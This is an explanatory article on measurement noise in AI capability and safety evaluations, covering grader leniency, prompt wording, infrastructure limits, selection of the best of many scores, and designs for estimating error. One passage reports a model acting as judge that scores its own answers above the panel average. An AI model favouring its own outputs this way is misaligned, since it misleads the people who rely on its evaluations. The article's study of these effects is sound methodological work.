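# Estimating unknown measurement noise in AI capability and safety evaluations

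## Measured scores, true values and unknown noise

An AI evaluation is a test of an AI system. Capability evaluations test what the system can do, such as repairing software or answering chemistry questions. Safety evaluations test what it will do in situations where it could cause harm, such as when a user asks for help with a violent crime. The usual format is a benchmark, which consists of a set of tasks, a rule for marking the outputs, and a score, most often the percentage of tasks on which the system succeeds. Companies quote these scores when they release a model, and governments and forecasters rely on them. But a score comes from one run of a procedure, and it would usually change with new random draws, reworded questions or a different person marking the answers.

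The quantity that evaluators want to know is the *latent value*, X. Nobody observes it directly. What they observe is the *measured score*, Y, and the *measurement noise*, e, is whatever separates the two:

Y = X + e

If a model's latent value is 62% and it scores 65%, the noise, e, in that score is +3 points. The equation is always true because any two numbers have a difference. It becomes useful only with assumptions about e.

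The standard assumptions come from the theory of mental tests, and Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, a Stanford textbook, carry them over to AI. Errors average zero over repeated measurements, they have no correlation with the true score, and the error on one occasion has no correlation with the error on another. If noise and latent value are uncorrelated, their variances add:

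Var(Y) = Var(X) + Var(e)

The share Var(X)/Var(Y) is the *reliability* of the scores.

Truong and Koyejo define the true score as the average over hypothetical repetitions of the measurement. Errors then average zero by definition, and a mistake that recurs in every repetition, such as a wrong answer key, becomes part of the true score. If the true score X is instead defined as the quantity evaluators want to know, the mistake stays in the error e, which can then be biased in one direction. People who act on a score need this wider definition of error, because a constant inflation of five points misleads them at least as much as a random error of that size.

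On pass/fail tasks, the size of the noise depends on the latent value, even though the two are uncorrelated. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, writes the score on a single question as the model's average score on that question plus a random part. If a model solves a task 70% of the time, one attempt yields 1 or 0, so the noise is +0.3 with probability 0.7 and −0.7 with probability 0.3. This noise averages zero and has a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. For a task that the model solves 95% of the time, the variance is below 0.05. Methods that require fully independent noise therefore do not fit such data without modification.

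### Where noise enters

A language model writes by drawing one token (a word or part of a word) after another at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draws are. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts by agents at SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repair tasks. An agent is a language model inside a program, called a scaffold, that lets it use tools over many steps. A score based on one attempt per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature zero, where the model should always take the most likely token. Attempts often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, and the small differences grew into different strategies.

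Two studies appear to disagree about how much prompt wording affects evaluation results. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) paraphrased benchmark questions and added typos, stray spaces and padding characters, without changing the right answers. These changes accounted for up to half of the variance in whether a given model got an item right. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) attributes less than 0.5% of the variance in a safety score to prompt wording. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across his four prompt variants.

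Romanou and colleagues divide up the variance of single outcomes, while Messing divides up the variance of an average, in which flips on individual items largely cancel. Romanou and colleagues' figure is also an upper bound, because they ran each condition once and so could not separate the effect of wording from the random draws just described. The effect depends on the type of change and the model. Averaged over six benchmarks, the worst word-level damage lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by about 6.5 points and the worst paraphrase lowered it by only 0.4, though paraphrases lowered GPT-5's by 5.7. Typos mostly lower scores, so this part of the noise does not average to zero.

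Graders can account for much of the variance in a score. A grader is the person, program or language model that decides whether an output succeeds or fails. Messing had three language models judge 141 responses from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Differences in the judges' overall leniency made up 43.8% of the score's variance. Disagreement over particular responses added 16.7%, and differences in how the judges reacted to prompt wording added 12.4%. A lenient judge is lenient on the whole set, so adding items does not average the leniency away. The exact percentages are uncertain because the study used only three judges and 36 underlying prompts, but the three judge-related shares together stayed between 68% and 83% whichever judge Messing left out.

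Answer keys also contain errors. A wrong key penalises a correct answer in every run, and it lowers the strongest models' scores most, since they are the most likely to answer correctly. This pattern makes wrong keys detectable. Truong and Koyejo describe a search for items on which success correlates negatively with success on the rest of the benchmark. Across nine benchmarks, up to 84% of the fifty most suspicious items had real faults, such as a wrong key, ambiguous wording or a grading bug.

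Some evaluations also depend on measurements of people. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, reports a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Somebody has to time or estimate this for each task, and people differ in speed. The resulting error is in the scale used to measure models, so it affects the results of every model tested on the same tasks.

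Computing infrastructure is an easily overlooked source of noise. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports an experiment that ran the same model under six resource limits on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks at a computer's command line. Infrastructure errors caused 5.8% of tasks to fail when the specified memory and processor allowance was strictly enforced, 2.1% at three times the allowance, and 0.5% with no cap. The success rate barely changed up to three times the allowance, because most of the attempts that crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that, success rose by almost 4 percentage points while infrastructure errors fell by only 1.6, since agents could now install large packages and try solutions that needed a lot of memory. Overall, the success rate was 6 points higher with no cap than under strict enforcement. Terminal-Bench has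 since used Anthropic's method to recalibrate time, processor and memory limits for version 4.0 of its tasks.

The last source is how well evaluators prompted and equipped the model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes that each Terminal-Bench result is for a model combined with an agent tool, because the tool can change performance. Whether these effects count as noise depends on the question. Someone choosing a product wants to measure the combination, so the tool's effect is part of the result. But if the aim is to find the most a model could do in capable hands, a poor prompt or clumsy tool introduces an error, nearly always downward. Such errors are harmful in tests for dangerous capabilities because they can make a model look safer than it is.

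### A precise measurement of the wrong thing

A score with no noise can still mislead. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, observes that researchers often report benchmark results as if they were the capability itself. Users care whether a system can do mathematics, and a particular set of questions is only a proxy for that. *Construct validity* is how well a test reflects what it is supposed to measure. If a model memorised the answers during training, its scores may be consistent across repeated runs but reflect its memory rather than its mathematical ability. Truong and Koyejo give the limiting case of a benchmark made of 1,000 copies of one easy question, which would have extremely high internal consistency and almost no validity.

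Whether an error counts as noise or invalidity depends on how X is defined. Messing treats judges' correctness as a validity issue because his framework measures how much results vary, not how far they are from the truth. If X is the share of responses that are truly unsafe, a judge's mistakes are measurement noise, and evaluators need to estimate grader error rates. If X is how safely the model would behave with millions of users, the gap between the test prompts and real use is a further problem, which estimates of grader error don't measure. Whether the effect of memory limits in Anthropic's experiment counts as noise also depends on X, because tight limits reward lean programs while loose ones reward agents that exploit whatever resources they have. Evaluators should therefore define X in writing before they estimate anything about e.

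### Assumptions, identification and the number 25

A *parametric* assumption is that a distribution belongs to a family whose members are each specified by a few numbers. A normal distribution, for example, is specified by its mean and variance. A *non-parametric* analysis doesn't assume such a family, but it typically keeps other strong assumptions, such as that noise averages zero or is independent of the latent value. Messing's model assumes that its leftover errors are normally distributed. The usual standard error of an average, as Miller describes it, requires only a finite variance and many independently drawn questions.

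A quantity is *identified* if unlimited data from the same design would determine its value under the stated assumptions. If it is not identified, collecting more data from that design reduces statistical uncertainty but still cannot determine the value. The *identified set* contains all the values consistent with both the data distribution and the assumptions. If the set has more than one member, the quantity is partially identified.

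Suppose evaluators test a very large number of models on a benchmark, once each, and the scores, in percentage points, are normally distributed with variance 25. Assume that each score is the sum of a latent value and independent noise with mean zero. The sum of two independent normal variables is also normal, and its variance is the sum of theirs. Normal latent values with variance 16 and normal noise with variance 9 would therefore produce exactly this distribution of scores, and so would latent values with variance 24 and noise with variance 1. Testing ten thousand more models once each would give a more precise estimate of the total variance but would not show how much of it is noise. The identified set for the noise variance runs from 0 to 25.

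Whether the noise variance is 9 or 1 matters when comparing two models that score 4 points apart. If it is 9, the noise in the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of √(9 + 9), about 4.2 points, so noise alone could easily produce the gap. If it is 1, the standard deviation is about 1.4 points, and the gap is almost three times as large. An example in Truong and Koyejo lies in the same identified set. They start with a score standard deviation of 5 (variance 25) and a reliability of 0.90, and derive a noise standard deviation of about 1.58, or a variance of 2.5. The arithmetic is correct, but the reliability has to come from additional data, usually repeats, which are second measurements with some source of noise drawn again.

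Dropping the assumption that latent values and noise are normal changes nothing here, because Harald Cramér proved in 1936 that if the sum of two independent variables is normal, both variables are normal (counting a constant as a normal variable with zero variance). Dropping independence widens the range of possible answers, because the latent variance can then exceed 25. For example, if errors tend to raise the scores of weak models and lower those of strong ones, a latent variance of 36 and a noise variance of 9 with a covariance of −10 also give 36 + 9 − 20 = 25. Outside knowledge can narrow the range. An evaluator who assumes independence and has good reason to put the noise variance at 9 or less can conclude that the latent variance lies between 16 and 25, which may be precise enough for the decision at hand.

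The average score is ambiguous in a similar way. From the scores alone, we can't tell whether every score is 3 points too high or the models are 3 points better.

### The tasks at hand or the tasks they stand for

X also depends on which tasks it covers. It can be the model's success rate on exactly the tasks in the benchmark, or its success rate over a wider population of tasks from which the benchmark's tasks are a sample. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) summarises *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) in *New Report*, which calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy.

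An example from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows why the two need different error bars. Model A answers 50 of 100 true/false questions correctly and model B answers 52, and each model gives the same answers every time. On those 100 questions, B is better by two, with no uncertainty. But if the questions are a sample from a larger population, the number that A gets right has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5, so another equally good set of 100 questions could easily reverse the order.

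Models that answer at random fall in between. Miller works with a population of questions on which the model's chances of success spread evenly from 0 to 1. The variance between questions is then 1/12 and the average variance within a question 1/6. For 100 questions, those figures imply the following standard errors (the typical size of the noise in the average score), in percentage points:

| How the model answers | These 100 questions | The wider population |
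|---|---|---|
| One answer per question | 4.1 | 5.0 |
| Average of six answers per question | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| Average of unlimited answers | 0 | 2.9 |
| One answer per question at temperature zero | 0 | 5.0 |

Sampling more answers per question can remove the noise for the fixed set of questions. For the population of questions, it can't reduce the noise below 2.9 points, and only adding questions can lower that limit. Setting the temperature to zero needs no extra answers, but it is a bad way to reduce noise for the population. It turns a 60% chance of success into a certain success and a 40% chance into a certain failure, which spreads the questions further apart. It can also change the true average being estimated. In another of Miller's examples, the model's true average rises from 2/3 to 3/4 when the temperature drops to zero.

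The choice of target can change whether two models are judged to differ. NIST reports that on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy (on the fixed set of questions) but not in generalized accuracy (across the wider population of questions). The common formula for the standard error, the standard deviation of the results divided by the square root of the number of questions, suits the population but gives intervals that are too wide for the fixed set. Graders involve a similar choice. Messing's intervals allow for judges he did not use. When the target is the chosen panel alone, he finds these intervals too cautious, covering the right answer 99% to 100% of the time instead of 95%.

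Wang would reserve the fixed target for cases where the particular questions matter in themselves, such as a driving test with published questions or a list of important open problems. Most evaluators want to generalise, so the population is usually the right target. However, Miller describes this population as hypothetical and unseen, and benchmark builders seldom draw questions at random from any larger set. The standard error can be adjusted for some departures from random sampling. Where several questions concern the same passage of text, Miller computes it from whole groups of questions, which raises it from 0.44 to 1.34 points on the reading test DROP. If the builders kept only questions that earlier models had failed, no formula for the standard error can correct for that selection, and the result holds at best for other questions chosen in the same way.

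## What ignored noise does to a reported result

Noise with an average of zero does not bias an average score. If evaluators ignore it, however, it can bias their judgments of which models cross a threshold and which model is best, as well as the error bars they attach to scores.

### Inflated tails

One of the splits that fitted the earlier variance of 25 has latent values with a standard deviation of 4 points across a large group of models, and independent noise with a standard deviation of 3. The scores have a standard deviation of 5, so 10 points above the mean is 2.5 standard deviations for latent values but only 2 for scores. If both distributions are normal, 0.6% of models have latent values more than 10 points above the mean, while 2.3% have scores that far above it.

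Now suppose a developer requires extra safeguards for any model that scores more than 10 points above the mean on a test of dangerous skills. Of 10,000 models, 62 truly exceed the threshold, 228 score above it, and only about 40 do both. More than four-fifths of the flagged models don't need the safeguards, while about 22 models that do need them go unflagged. Lowering the threshold would catch more of those 22 but also produce more false alarms, and the developer can't weigh one against the other without knowing the size of the noise. A model that scores exactly 10 points above the mean has an expected latent value only 6.4 points above it (10 × 16/25).

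Decisions about individual models can be wrong even when the overall share above a threshold is right. With the threshold at the mean, half the models lie above it on both true and measured scores, but noise puts about 20% of models on the wrong side.

These figures depend on normality. Without it, independent noise with mean zero still can't reduce the average amount by which scores exceed a threshold, if scores below the threshold count as exceeding it by zero. But it can reduce the share of models that score above the threshold. For example, if 10% of models have a true score of 10.5 and the rest have a true score of 0, normal noise with a standard deviation of 3 leaves only 5.7% of models with measured scores above 10.

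When failures are rare, a grader's false alarms can outnumber the true failures. Noise in measurements of how long tasks take humans flattens the curve that relates task length to success.

### The highest of many scores

If twenty models have the same true score and each measurement has independent, normal noise with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest of the twenty scores will be about 5.6 points too high on average, or 1.87 standard deviations. Each measurement is unbiased on its own, and the bias comes from selecting the highest. The average excess is 1.7 points for the best of two models and 7.5 for the best of a hundred. For some other noise distributions with the same standard deviation, the best of twenty can be up to 9.1 points too high on average.

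If the models' latent values differ, part of the winner's lead is real. With the latent standard deviation of 4 used above, the best of twenty scores averages 9.3 points above the mean, while the winning model's latent value averages 6.0 points above it.

A developer can also select among versions of one model. Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, converts the votes into Elo ratings, a scale borrowed from chess. Messing cites a finding by Singh and colleagues that 27 private variants of Llama 4 were tested on Chatbot Arena before launch and that only the top score was published. Using 4,676 Arena matches, he estimated how much a developer could gain from noise alone by reporting the best of 27 scores. The gain was 45 Elo points with human votes and 56 with one language model as judge and one prompt. A 56-point advantage raises the expected win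 rate from 50% to about 58%. Averaging over three judges and five prompts reduced the gain to 32 points.

More votes reduce only some of this noise. The matches gave a median of 163 votes per model. At 3,464 votes per model, Messing projects a gain of 10 points under human voting, 7 with the averaged judges, and 41 with one judge and one prompt. The 41-point figure assumes the developer can exploit differences between judges and prompts. If a leaderboard used one fixed judge and prompt, any error common to all variants would cancel.

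### Errors that more items do not remove

Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 80% on tasks marked 0 or 1. With n independent items, the usual standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/n). Now add a grader error that is the same for every item, with a standard deviation of 2 points across the graders that the evaluator might have used. The variance of the score becomes

0.16/n + 0.02²

Only the first term shrinks as the test grows. *Coverage* is the share of repeated evaluations in which the interval contains the true value, and it should be 95% for a 95% interval. If the grader error is normal, the results are as follows:

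| Items | Usual 95% interval (points) | Interval needed (points) | Coverage of the usual interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±7.8 | ±8.8 | 92% |
| 400 | ±3.9 | ±5.5 | 83% |
| 2,500 | ±1.6 | ±4.2 | 53% |
| 10,000 | ±0.8 | ±4.0 | 30% |

More data makes the score slightly more accurate but makes the usual confidence interval much too narrow. Even an unlimited number of items marked by one such grader would give no more precision than 400 items marked perfectly.

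Test items can also share errors. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) tested a small mathematics model on GSM-Symbolic, which contains many variants of each of its school-maths templates. When Qiu drew 100 problems from 100 templates, the standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points. With ten variants from each of ten templates, it was 9.2 points. The usual interval was about 13.5 points wide in both designs, so its coverage fell from 99% to 51%.

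The standard formula for this effect multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of problems per source and ρ is the correlation between scores on problems from the same source. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74 from a separate set of questions. With ten problems per template, this multiplies the variance by about 7.7, so 100 problems carry roughly as much information as 13 independent ones. For tasks from the same software repository, ρ was much lower, about 0.04 on SWE-bench Verified, but drawing all 40 tasks from one repository still lowered coverage from 95% to 83%.

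### What the usual error bars include

The usual error bar, which Miller recommended in 2024 when most published benchmark results had none, extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the mean score. The common formula estimates the standard error from the spread of scores across questions. With one answer per question, that spread reflects both which questions were drawn and the randomness of the model's answers, so the error bar includes both. It omits any error that moves all the scores together, such as one from a lenient judge or an unlucky prompt, because such a shift leaves their spread unchanged.

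Even for the noise it does include, the formula is unreliable on small benchmarks. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 benchmark results with known true accuracies. With 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. The formula fails completely when the observed rate is 0% or 100%. If a model gives no harmful answers in 20 attempts, for example, the interval has zero width. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives the paper recommends, runs from 0% to 16% in this case. It is better for small tests, but it also leaves out grader error, so in the 10,000-item example above it too would contain the true value only about 30% of the time.

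Miller's adjustment for related questions is also limited because it needs a reasonable number of separate groups. Qiu tested a close equivalent that resamples whole groups of problems from the evaluated set. Its intervals covered the truth 85% of the time with ten templates. With a single software repository they covered it 0% of the time, because tasks from one repository contain no information about how repositories differ. Intervals widened using ρ from earlier results covered the truth 93% to 98% of the time on the concentrated designs, but for pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds, their coverage fell as low as 76%.

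Error bars can also be too wide. When two models answer the same questions, some questions are hard for both, and subtracting the scores question by question removes much of that shared variation. Wang gives figures for models with about 50% accuracy on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If analysts treat the two scores as unrelated, a gap has to reach 11 points to be significant at the 5% level. Comparing the scores question by question lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4 points for typical pairs of models. An analyst who ignores the pairing may therefore dismiss a real improvement.

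Many published intervals are narrower than Miller's because they count only the variation between runs on the same tasks. Messing lists MLE-bench, PaperBench and Terminal-Bench 2.0 among the benchmarks that report such intervals. On the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard, these intervals do not overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. Messing reanalysed 22,198 trials of 17 models under six scaffolds, adding the uncertainty from the choice of tasks and from some models suiting some scaffolds better than others. The ​latter had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. With both sources included, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. The narrower intervals are appropriate only for measuring performance on the benchmark's 89 tasks under one scaffold. Differences in computing resources add further uncertainty, and Anthropic advises scepticism about leads below 3 points until the set-ups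 are documented and matched.

### Total evaluation error

Messing calls his framework *total evaluation error*. An evaluator starts with a small pilot that tries each item with several prompt wordings, judges and temperatures, and repeats some of the calls. A statistical model then divides the variance among these factors, their pairwise combinations and leftover noise. With N items, V prompts, M judges and R repeats, the projected variance of the average score is, leaving out the temperature terms:

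item/N + prompt/V + judge/M + (item × prompt)/NV + (item × judge)/NM + (prompt × judge)/VM + leftover/NVM + repeat/NVMR

Each name in the formula stands for an estimated variance. "Item × judge", for example, is the variance from judges disagreeing about particular items. Adding items shrinks only the terms that are divided by N, so it can't bring the total below the sum of the prompt and judge terms. An evaluator can use the formula to compare designs before paying for them.

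In the safety study described earlier, judges accounted for most of the variance. Using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Using five prompts, three judges and eight repeats would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. In this study and another on political ideology, ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones, so the corrected ones were roughly two to three times as large.

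For the Chatbot Arena study, Messing had three language models judge the 4,676 matches, each with five versions of the prompt. He simulated an evaluator who uses one judge and one prompt and computes the ordinary confidence interval, then checked how often that interval contained the average over all fifteen combinations of judge and prompt. Coverage was reasonable with 100 matches but only 78% with 2,000, because the interval narrowed around the average for the one combination used. The corrected interval contained the overall average at least 95% of the time. The simulation measures the error from picking one of the fifteen combinations, so it can't detect a bias that all three judges share.

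Comparison with human votes gives independent evidence that averaging over judges and prompts made the judgments more accurate, in addition to making them more stable. When the judges rated answers from 1 to 5, averaging raised agreement with the human voters from 67.0% to 72.5%. The gain was much smaller when the judges chose directly between two answers, from 68.3% to 69.6%.

The MMLU study scored answers with an answer key instead of judges. Messing compared three ways to use a fixed budget of calls on a pool of 200 questions. A design that asked each question three times with one prompt had 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of the design guided by his framework. Asking each question once worked better until the questions ran out, after which its error stopped falling. The guided design used up the questions first and then added new prompt wordings, and at large budgets its error was about half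 that of the one-prompt design. Its intervals covered the true accuracy at least 97% of the time. Ordinary intervals covered it 91% and 93% of the time at the two smallest budgets.

The MMLU results depend on which prompts count as versions of the same test. Messing excluded a fifth prompt that didn't tell the model to answer with a letter, because many of its responses were cut off. Including it and marking those responses wrong would have raised the share of variance due to prompts from under 3% to 70%. Excluding a faulty prompt is reasonable, but an evaluator who had only that prompt could not have found the fault by comparing prompts.

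### One benchmark, three winners

The choice of judge can change a ranking. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five models answer each of the 80 two-part questions in MT-Bench, a conversation test, ten times. The same models then scored every answer from 1 to 10. With one answer per question and one judge, the winner was Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, depending on the judge. Qwen 2.5 7B came last when the scores of all five judges were averaged, but tied for first when it was the judge.

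Their estimates for GPT-5.2 show why 80 questions were not enough to prevent this. The variance between questions was 0.634, almost twice the 0.339 between judges. Averaging over 80 questions reduced the question variance to 0.008 but left the judge variance at 0.339. This calculation does not require normality.

Zhu and colleagues then resampled the data 5,000 times, with five judge calls per question. When one judge marked everything, the top model differed from the five-judge winner in 51% of the samples. Rotating the judges cut this to 20% with the same number of calls. Much of the remaining instability came from a near tie among the top three models, which averaged 8.75, 8.72 and 8.61. On MindEval, a test of mental-health support with larger gaps between models, using a single judge changed the winner in 20% of samples and rotating judges never did. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025),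 in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, found a more fragile lead on Chatbot Arena, where removing two votes, 0.003% of the total, changed which version of GPT-4 came first.

A judge that is equally lenient to every model raises all the scores without changing their order, but leniency that depends on the model can reverse rankings. On MindEval, Claude as a judge scored its own answers 0.41 points above the panel's average and every other model's answers below the panel's average. Rotating the judges can balance such differences within the panel, but a preference that all five judges share would remain in the average.

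Rankings can therefore stay stable even when scores contain large errors. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, found defects in 28 of the 89 Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks. Fixing them raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points, but the old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.96. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports that changing the judge on a set of cybersecurity benchmarks moved no model's score by more than 0.22 points. Across nine models, the second judge agreed with 99.6% of the first one's verdicts.

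Clear marking criteria probably help, but they don't guarantee stable model rankings. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, reworded LLM judges' instructions and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement averaged 0.69 on whether an answer followed from the evidence supplied and 0.28 on MT-Bench. They report that rewording could still reverse model rankings on the more objective tasks.

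Safety scores can be much less stable than safety rankings. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tests six models with twelve versions of a judge's prompt. Only models in the middle of the ranking changed places. But on requests involving copyright, the measured rate of harmful responses varied by 39.6 percentage points with the prompt's wording. The same responses could therefore pass or fail a limit on that rate, depending on which version of the prompt the judge was given.

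## Repeating the measurement, and what repetition cannot show

Evaluators can't tell from one score per model how much of the variance between models is noise. Repeating the measurement lets them estimate the noise that changes between repeats, because each model's latent value stays the same. Repeats don't reveal noise that also stays the same, so evaluators have to decide what to vary.

### What two repeats reveal

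Suppose evaluators test every model in a large group twice:

Y₁ = X + e₁ and Y₂ = X + e₂

The covariance of Y₁ and Y₂ measures how strongly the two scores rise and fall together across the group. Multiplying out gives

Cov(Y₁, Y₂) = Var(X) + Cov(X, e₁) + Cov(X, e₂) + Cov(e₁, e₂)

If the errors are uncorrelated with the latent value and with each other, the last three terms are zero and the covariance equals the latent variance. This holds for distributions of any shape with finite variance. It also holds for pass/fail tasks, where the size of the noise depends on the latent value, because it requires only zero correlation, not full independence.

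In the earlier example, the models' scores have a variance of 25. If a second round of scores also has a variance of 25, and the covariance between the rounds is 16, then the latent variance is 16, the noise variance is 25 − 16 = 9, and the reliability is 16/25 = 0.64. Averaging two rounds lowers the noise variance to 4.5 and raises the reliability to 0.78, and averaging four gives 2.25 and 0.88.

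Subtracting one score from the other removes the latent value, since Y₁ − Y₂ = e₁ − e₂. The variance of the difference is 18 in this example, and half of that is the noise variance, again 9. Evaluators can therefore estimate the noise for a single model by running it many times. But reliability also depends on how much the latent values vary within the group of models. Among closely matched models with a latent variance of 4, the same noise gives a reliability of only 4/13, or 0.31.

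The noise variance of 9 is an average, and some tasks may be much noisier than others. In the AILuminate safety data, Messing found that the variance between identical calls ranged from 0.001 for specialised advice to 0.033 for sex crimes. The variance also doesn't show whether the noise consists of many small errors or a few huge ones, and estimating its full distribution requires stronger assumptions.

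### Choosing what to repeat

Suppose the same language model judges both rounds and prefers the style of some models to that of others. Its preference is an error, s, that recurs in both scores. If s is uncorrelated with the latent value, then

Cov(Y₁, Y₂) = Var(X) + Var(s)

A covariance of 16 could then consist of a latent variance of 10 and a shared-error variance of 6. An analyst who overlooked s would report a reliability of 0.64 instead of the true 10/25 = 0.40, and would mistake the judge's preferences for real differences between models. If a second judge with unrelated preferences marked the second round, the covariance would drop to 10. A judge that is equally lenient to every model doesn't affect the covariance. Changing judges would reveal that leniency by shifting the average score, but would not show which judge was right.

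Other sources of noise work the same way:

| What the evaluators redraw | What the disagreement includes | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs, with the same prompt and grader | Randomness in the model's answers and in the grader's verdicts | Effects of wording, grader leniency and machine settings |
| The grader, on stored outputs | Differences between graders | Randomness in the answers; mistakes that all the graders make |
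| The prompt wording, with new outputs | Effects of wording, plus randomness in the answers | Grader leniency; wrong answer keys |
| The machine or the day, with new outputs | Crashes, time limits and server load, plus randomness in the answers | Anything that all the machines and days have in common |

Evaluators can test a new grader by marking the old outputs again. A new prompt wording requires new outputs, so the difference in scores combines noise from the wording with ordinary variation between runs. Evaluators can separate the two by also repeating the old wording. If half the average squared difference between two scores is 6 with the same wording and 9 with different wordings, then wording contributes 3. Differences between days are harder to interpret because a company may have updated the model in the meantime, which would change the latent value itself.

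Each repeat also has to sample a new answer, because if the software returns a stored copy of the first one, the measured noise is zero. Wang found that Llama models run on vLLM, a program for serving language models, gave less varied answers than expected, and he suspects faulty settings.

Ordinary reruns keep the original wording of each question. In *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, Jo and Wilson (2025) treat the score on a question as the sum of the model's true accuracy, an effect of the phrasing, and random error. If the true accuracy were 5 points higher and the phrasing effect 5 points lower, the scores would look the same, so even unlimited reruns with one phrasing can't identify either quantity. They propose asking each question in many different ways and defining true accuracy as the average over all natural rewordings.

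They tried this on seven open models with between 1 and 7 billion parameters. In 38 of 56 combinations of model and task, the original benchmark gave a systematically different score from the reworded one, by up to 15 points in either direction. On a rhyming task, the original wording lowered one model's score and raised two others', so it also distorted comparisons between models. GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, also showed some bias. The method depends on the rewordings being a fair sample of how people would ask the question, which we can't confirm from the scores.

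### Crossed and nested designs

When evaluators vary several things at once, the design determines which sources of noise they can separate. In a *crossed* design every grader scores every output, while in a *nested* design each grader scores a different set.

Suppose three graders each score the same 100 outputs on a scale from 0 to 100. Each score is the overall average, plus the quality of the output, plus the leniency of the grader, plus a leftover. The analyst first computes three *mean squares*:

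- For outputs, take the variance of the 100 output averages and multiply it by 3.
- For graders, take the variance of the three grader averages and multiply it by 100.
- For the leftover, subtract the output and grader effects from each score and compute the variance of what remains, dividing by the degrees of freedom (99 × 2).

If the effects have zero mean and are uncorrelated, the expected values of these mean squares are

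outputs: 3 × output variance + leftover variance
graders: 100 × grader variance + leftover variance
leftover: leftover variance

If the data give 57, 409 and 9, the output variance is (57 − 9)/3 = 16, the grader variance is (409 − 9)/100 = 4, and the leftover variance is 9. The output variance also equals the average covariance between pairs of graders, so this method extends the two-repeat result to three repeats. It needs no assumption about the shape of any distribution.

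*Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) gives formulas for two kinds of reliability. Relative reliability counts only errors that can change the order of the outputs. With one grader it is 16/(16 + 9) = 0.64. Absolute reliability also counts leniency, and is 16/(16 + 9 + 4) = 0.55. Averaging all three graders' scores raises these to 0.84 and 0.79. Relative reliability is appropriate for ranking outputs that the same graders have marked. A rule that blocks any output scoring above a fixed limit requires absolute reliability, because a lenient grader shifts every output's score relative to the limit.

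When each grader scores each output only once, the leftover variance combines graders' stable opinions about particular outputs with variation that would change on a second reading. Separating the two requires the same grader to score the same output again. Larger designs have the same limitation. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) crosses 300 people, two essay tasks, six text encoders and four scoring methods. Its 14,400 scores allow estimates of 15 variance components, but the last one still mixes the four-way interaction with pure error.

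Estimates of small variance components can come out negative, which is impossible for a true variance, so analysts usually report them as zero. Having few graders is a more serious problem. If graders' leniency is normally distributed and its variance is estimated as 4 from three graders, the 95% confidence interval for its standard deviation runs from about 1 to about 13 points.

Now suppose the three graders split 300 outputs, 100 each. Within each grader's set, the scores have a variance of 25, but the analyst cannot tell from the data that 16 of it comes from the outputs and 9 from the leftover. The analyst can still estimate the variance in leniency if the outputs were assigned to graders at random. If one grader marked all the questions about weapons and another all those about self-harm, the analyst cannot separate leniency from topic.

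A nested design can still give a slightly more precise average for the same number of gradings, because it covers more outputs. In this example, the standard error over a wider population of outputs and graders is 1.19 points for the nested design and 1.23 for the crossed design. A sensible compromise is a small crossed pilot like Messing's, followed by a main run that spreads many outputs over many graders.

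Attempts are necessarily nested within tasks, because the third attempt at one task doesn't correspond to the third attempt at another. Designs can also combine nesting with crossing. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) nests writing tasks within two task types, while the same raters score both types.

### Two studies of where the noise comes from

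Wang splits the variance of a model's scores into a part between questions and a part within them:

total variance = variance between the questions' average scores + average variance of answers to the same question

This identity holds for any distribution with a finite variance. He had about 1,000 answers per question from each model on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, which was enough to measure both parts almost directly. He also applied the split to the difference between two models' scores on the same question.

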